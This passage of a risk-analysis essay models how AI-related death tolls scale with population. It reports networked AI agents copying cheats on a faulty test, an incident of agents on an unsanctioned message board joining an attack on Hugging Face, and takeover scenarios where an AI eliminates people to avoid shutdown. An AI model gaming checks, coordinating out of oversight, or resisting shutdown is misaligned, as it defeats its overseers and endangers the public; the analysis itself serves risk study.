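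In the largest test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others never did. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

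Copying may not explain all of the increase. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail without cheating. The spread was also easy to slow. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also responded differently to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a network with many agents like it might slow the spread of cheating, much as a partly vaccinated population slows the spread of a disease.

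All of these networks were the same size, so we can't estimate b from them. If every agent sees six neighbours however large the network is, b should be about 1, as it was in the simulated epidemics where individuals kept a constant number of contacts. This doesn't apply when every agent can read the same record, because one cheat then reaches everybody.

Vaid found that about 1.3 percent of agents in teams of 256 cheated when the shared record was empty. At that rate, the chance that at least one agent cheats is 18 percent in a team of 16 and 96 percent in a team of 256. If the check accepts the first cheat and 94 percent of the other agents then copy it, the expected number of cheaters rises from about 3 in the smaller team to about 230 in the larger one. A team 16 times as large would then have, on average, more than 80 times as many cheaters, so b is about 1.6.

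METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Pathogens

A pathogen that someone made or obtained with AI's help would spread through people, and AI would matter mainly before the release. It might make a release more likely, by enabling more people to attempt one. It might also make the release more severe, if the disease spread more easily or killed more of those it infected. After that, reach would depend on human contact, as it does for a natural disease. The expected number of deaths a year is

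releases per year × population × share infected × share of infected people who die

For illustration, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that causes an epidemic. The disease has an R0 of 1.5 and kills 1 percent of the people it infects, and the world has eight billion people. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Case | Deaths per release (millions) | Expected deaths per year |
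|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 47 | 47,000 |
| Releases twice as likely | 47 | 93,000 |
| R0 of 3 | 75 | 75,000 |
| Twice as deadly to those infected | 93 | 93,000 |
| Twice the population | 93 | 93,000 |

Per-capita rescaling (b = 1) would not account for any change in how often releases happen. If AI made attempts more common in proportion to compute, c would be 1 for expected deaths but still 0 for deaths per release. However, each attempt would still need a laboratory, materials and skilled people, so c for expected deaths is probably well below 1.

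An increase in R0 matters most if it moves R0 from below 1 to above 1. Raising R0 from 0.9 to 1.1 could turn an outbreak of about ten people into one of 1.4 billion.

AI could also reduce the share of people infected, by shortening the time needed to detect a disease and make a vaccine.

### From machines to people

A computer worm can kill people only through what the infected machines do or fail to do, so the number of infected machines doesn't measure deaths. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disabled terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, along with cash machines and airline systems. In 2017, WannaCry disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, another worm that year, caused more than $10 billion of damage, but that figure doesn't measure deaths either.

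Suppose a worm shuts down the computer systems of 50 hospitals for three days. If each hospital treats 200 emergency patients a day, and the failure adds one in 1,000 to each patient's risk of dying, 30 more people die. A worm that locked a million home computers might kill nobody. To predict deaths from the number of infected machines, a forecaster has to estimate how many people depend on each type of machine, how long it stays out of use and how well its users can manage without it. Hospitals that can go back to paper records may lose few patients even if the worm reaches every computer they own.

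Doubling the human population could then raise the toll or leave it unchanged. If there were twice as many hospitals and the worm disabled the same share of them, 60 people would die. If it still disabled 50, the toll would stay at 30, unless each hospital had twice as many patients. Growth in the number of machines is an even worse guide to the toll. The number of internet hosts grew 18,000-fold between 1988 and 2019, but the world's population grew by only about half, and nobody's life depended on most of the new machines.

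An attacker can also use captured machines to run digital workers that harm people. At the earlier estimate of 6 to 15 digital workers per chip, a worm that took over 10,000 chips as powerful as an H100 would provide 60,000 to 150,000 workers for fraud or further hacking. The worm would then increase K for another kind of harm, and the number of victims would depend on whatever limited that harm.

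## AI harm through shared systems and deliberate takeover

A computer worm has to break into every machine it harms, but a fault in a widely used AI model can reach users directly because they are already connected to it. More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies' models serve most of them, so one company's mistake could affect hundreds of millions of people on the same day. This would be a common-exposure harm, like the crop failures that follow a large volcanic eruption.

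As with other common exposures, b is 1 if everyone exposed faces the same risk, but here the exposed population is the model's users, not everyone in the world. If a company doubles its customers while the world's population stays the same, the death toll from a fault in its model also doubles.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-measured example so far involved ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

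The consequences were much wider than that share suggests. Communications of the ACM reports that hospitals cancelled operations and 911 call centres lost service for hours. Airlines had cancelled more than 3,400 American flights by 19 July, according to ASIS International's *CrowdStrike Software Glitch Affected 8.5 Million Computers, Hampering Travel, Healthcare, and More*. Microsoft attributes this to CrowdStrike's use by many companies that run critical services. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, used its software. HAP's *Calculating the Costs of a Global Tech Outage* (2024) gives an estimate of nearly $2 billion in losses for the largest American health care organisations alone.

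*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* looked for hospital systems that stopped responding over the internet just after the update. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent. At least 321 of the affected services recovered within six hours, while 43 were out for more than two days. CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement to the health technology site DHI. It objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, and hadn't allowed for an unrelated failure of Microsoft's cloud service around the same time. If the company is right, 34 percent is too high, but even a tenth of that would be more than three times the share of Windows machines affected.

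The study measured downtime, not deaths. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, has some evidence that losing computer systems can kill patients. During one attack, among people taken to nearby hospitals after a cardiac arrest, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. This suggests that a failure at one hospital can harm patients at others, but a single attack can't show how large this effect usually is.

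### Shared faults and separate faults

Sharing a system doesn't necessarily increase the average number of deaths. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each rely on an AI system that fails one day in 1,000. With the patient numbers and added risk from the earlier example of a worm in hospitals, each day of failure kills an average of 0.2 people per hospital. If the systems are separate, about one hospital's system fails on a typical day, and about 200 people die over 1,000 days. If all the hospitals share one system, the average over 1,000 days is still about 200 deaths, but they all happen on the day the system fails.

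The average is the same only if simultaneous failures are no more dangerous than separate ones. Ambulances can go elsewhere when one hospital's systems fail, but not when every hospital's do. If this triples the added risk, the shared failure kills 600 people instead of 200. Either way, b remains 1, because doubling the number of hospitals and patients would double the deaths. But a forecaster with a few years of data might have seen no failures.

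Organisations can protect themselves by buying AI from two suppliers, as long as the suppliers don't fail together. If each fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the other, both are out on one day in 10,000. If half of each supplier's failures come from a data centre they both use, both are out on about one day in 200.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages were common but it was unusual for all three services to fail at once. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* puts the first error report, from Anthropic, at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended at 9:16. OpenAI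 blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17, and later had a second period of errors. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to the affected "compute partners". Some of its own services were down for about three and a half hours.

No public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause, and they may have coincided by chance. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) counts the days when complaints about an AI service were more than ten times their usual level. Across four major AI apps, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, or about 14 percent of days for the average app. At that rate, three services that failed independently would all have such a day on the same date about once a year, though they would be less likely to fail within the same few hours. Growth in users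 may explain part of the rise in complaints.

### Why few shared faults kill

Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports that more than 35,000 Americans complained about ChatGPT on the day of the outage. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the harm as users' loss of access. An outage kills only when someone needs the service urgently and has no substitute, and most people who lose a chatbot for three hours can wait or use something else.

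An outage is also easy to notice. Wrong answers could do more harm because they might continue for weeks before anyone found the pattern. Suppose a model has a billion users, and each week one in 1,000 of them asks about a dose of medicine. A fault makes one in 1,000 of these answers dangerously wrong, and one in 100 of the people who receive one dies. The fault would kill ten people a week. With two billion users it would kill 20, so b is 1. The toll is small because only a tiny share of users is in danger.

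That share could grow as hospitals, power companies and other essential services come to depend on AI. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that AI could make fewer errors than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents, if one failure can bring down a whole connected system.

Everyone who uses a model is also exposed to any harmful aims that its training gave it. But copies of a model may not all act alike. For example, many of the OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face.

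### The argument that a takeover would kill everyone

Some researchers fear that an AI with harmful aims could take control of the world. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area within about five years unless something changes. The researcher thinks human extinction could be more likely than not, either quickly through a rogue AI or slowly as people lose control of society.

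In the argument for a quick extinction, an AI has a goal that people interfere with, either because they could switch it off or because they use land and energy that it needs. It does not have to hate them. It gains computing power, money and machines until nobody can stop it, and then it kills everyone.

In a deliberate takeover, the AI's aim would limit the harm. If the AI aims to kill everyone and has enough capacity, the toll is the whole population, N, so b = 1 and c = 0. This assumes that the AI has such an aim, that its capacity keeps growing, and that it can reach people wherever they live.

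### Whether an AI would want everyone dead

Bales notes that the usual arguments for expecting an AI takeover depend on the AI being both extremely capable and extremely eager for power. Sceptics doubt that AI will be either. They also expect developers to avoid building such a system and people with their own AI tools to be able to resist one.

Even an AI that sought power might not want to kill everybody. If it only wanted to avoid being switched off, and 10,000 people could do that, killing or disabling those people would be enough. The toll would be at most 10,000 whatever the world's population, so b would be 0. Once the AI was in control, it would have even less to fear from everyone else.

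People who worry about takeover can reply that survivors might build a rival AI, or that an AI indifferent to people might cover their farmland with power plants. In the second case, people would die as a side effect, and the death toll would depend on how much land the AI used. These replies show only that a limited aim could widen, as the aims of human perpetrators have.

### Whether its capacity would keep growing

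Suppose an AI kills one million people in the first month of an attack, and the number it kills doubles each month. If nobody stops it, it would kill the last of eight billion people in the thirteenth month, or the last of 16 billion in the fourteenth. Everyone dies in either world, so b is 1. If people stop it after six months, 63 million die in either world, and b is 0.

The main objection is that an AI would depend on people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines, so it would lose much of its capacity if it killed them early. To avoid this, it would first need robots that could do all of that work, and the bottlenecks outside computing that slow other kinds of AI harm would also slow building them. The preparations would also give people time to notice.

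A patient AI could wait until it no longer needed human workers, and people might build the robots that replace them because robots are useful. The AI's dependence on people therefore gives strong protection while essential work needs them, but that protection disappears if companies automate the work.

### Whether it could reach everyone

RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, examined this premise in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all. They tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change,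 but did not assess whether an AI would try.

| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Would living in a remote place help? |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 or more nuclear warheads | Probably not | Yes, because there are too few warheads to hit everyone |
| A combination of engineered pathogens | Plausible but very hard | Yes, for as long as the community stays isolated |
| Ordinary global warming | No | Yes, because people could move towards the poles |
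| A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes | No, because nowhere would remain habitable |

The answers differ because the methods' death tolls scale differently with population. The number of bombs limits how many people they can kill, and a pathogen needs contact between people to spread. Greenhouse gases would affect everyone, and the amount needed to make the Earth uninhabitable would be the same for a thousand people as for eight billion, so they are the most serious exception to the argument from dispersal. An AI would still have to produce a mass of gas somewhat smaller than the mass of plastic people make each year, without international monitors discovering it.

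Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any were missing. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI alone is unlikely to cause extinction at present, though it could still cause great devastation.

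The study gives good reasons to think that extinction would be difficult to cause, but it covers only methods that people already understand. A much more capable AI might find others. Human dispersal is also a stronger argument against extinction than against a very high death toll. Vermeer notes that a pathogen which killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Those 800,000 survivors would matter enormously for humanity's future, but they would reduce the death toll only from eight billion to 7.9992 billion, and b is 1 in both cases.

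A larger population can therefore make the toll higher and extinction less likely. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of eight billion people, an attack would have to kill all but at most one person in every two million. In the eighth century, when the world had 240 million people, it would have had to kill all but one in every 60,000.

The number of isolated communities matters too. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and an AI has a 99.9 percent chance of finding and killing each one. The chance that it kills them all is only about 1 in 22,000. If it searches again with the same odds against each community it missed, the chance rises to 99 percent. The second search would help much less if the missed communities were better hidden. Still, this explains why the takeover argument relies so heavily on an AI that never stops trying, and why Vermeer's fourth requirement is so important.

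### Harms that make each other worse

Takeover and shared faults could happen alongside cyberattacks, unemployment and epidemics. Bales argues that together these harms could be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, because some would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems were, and rich people, protected from many harms, might see little reason to act. Repeated emergencies could also exhaust institutions, as when COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.

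Bales aims to show that this is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, and he deliberately concentrates on cases that go badly. He acknowledges that harms can offset each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Some outcomes that concern him, such as a permanent dictatorship, could destroy humanity's prospects without killing most people, so the death toll, and therefore b, would not measure that loss.

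Where interacting harms do kill, adding up the toll of each cause is no longer enough, because some people die only because two harms reached them together. Suppose the first harm reaches a number of people proportional to N^b₁ and the second a number proportional to N^b₂. If the harms strike independently, the number of people reached by both is proportional to

N × N^(b₁−1) × N^(b₂−1) = N^(b₁+b₂−1)

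If an epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 struck a country of 100 million people and killed 1 percent of those it infected, about 583,000 people would die. If hackers also disabled 500 hospitals serving half the population for the whole epidemic, and this doubled the risk of death for infected people in those areas, another 291,000 would die.

In a country of 200 million with twice as many hospitals, the epidemic alone would kill 1.17 million people. If the hackers could still disable only 500 hospitals, which would serve a quarter of the population, the extra deaths would remain at 291,000. This matches the formula, since b₁ is 1, b₂ is 0 and the exponent for the extra deaths is 0. The exponent for the total is about 0.74. If a fault in shared software instead disabled half of the hospitals in each country, the extra deaths would also double from the smaller country to the larger, and b would be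 1.

The weakening of society that Bales describes could have a larger effect, because it could change b itself. If distrust or exhaustion weakened the public health measures that kept a disease's R0 below 1, b could rise from 0 to about 1.

Bales also thinks a takeover would be more likely to succeed in a weakened society, because AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would find it harder to recognise the danger and organise a response. The earlier attack kills 63 million people if it fails and everyone if it succeeds. The table shows its average toll for different chances of success.

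| Chance of success | Average toll, 8 billion people | Average toll, 16 billion people | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71 million | 79 million | 0.15 |
| 1% | 142 million | 222 million | 0.64 |
| 10% | 857 million | 1,657 million | 0.95 |

A forecaster who thinks a takeover is very unlikely to succeed should therefore use a low b for the average toll, even though b would be 1 for a successful one. The table uses the same chance of success for both worlds. If a larger population had more isolated communities or more people able to fight back, a takeover would be less likely to succeed in the larger world, and b would be lower.
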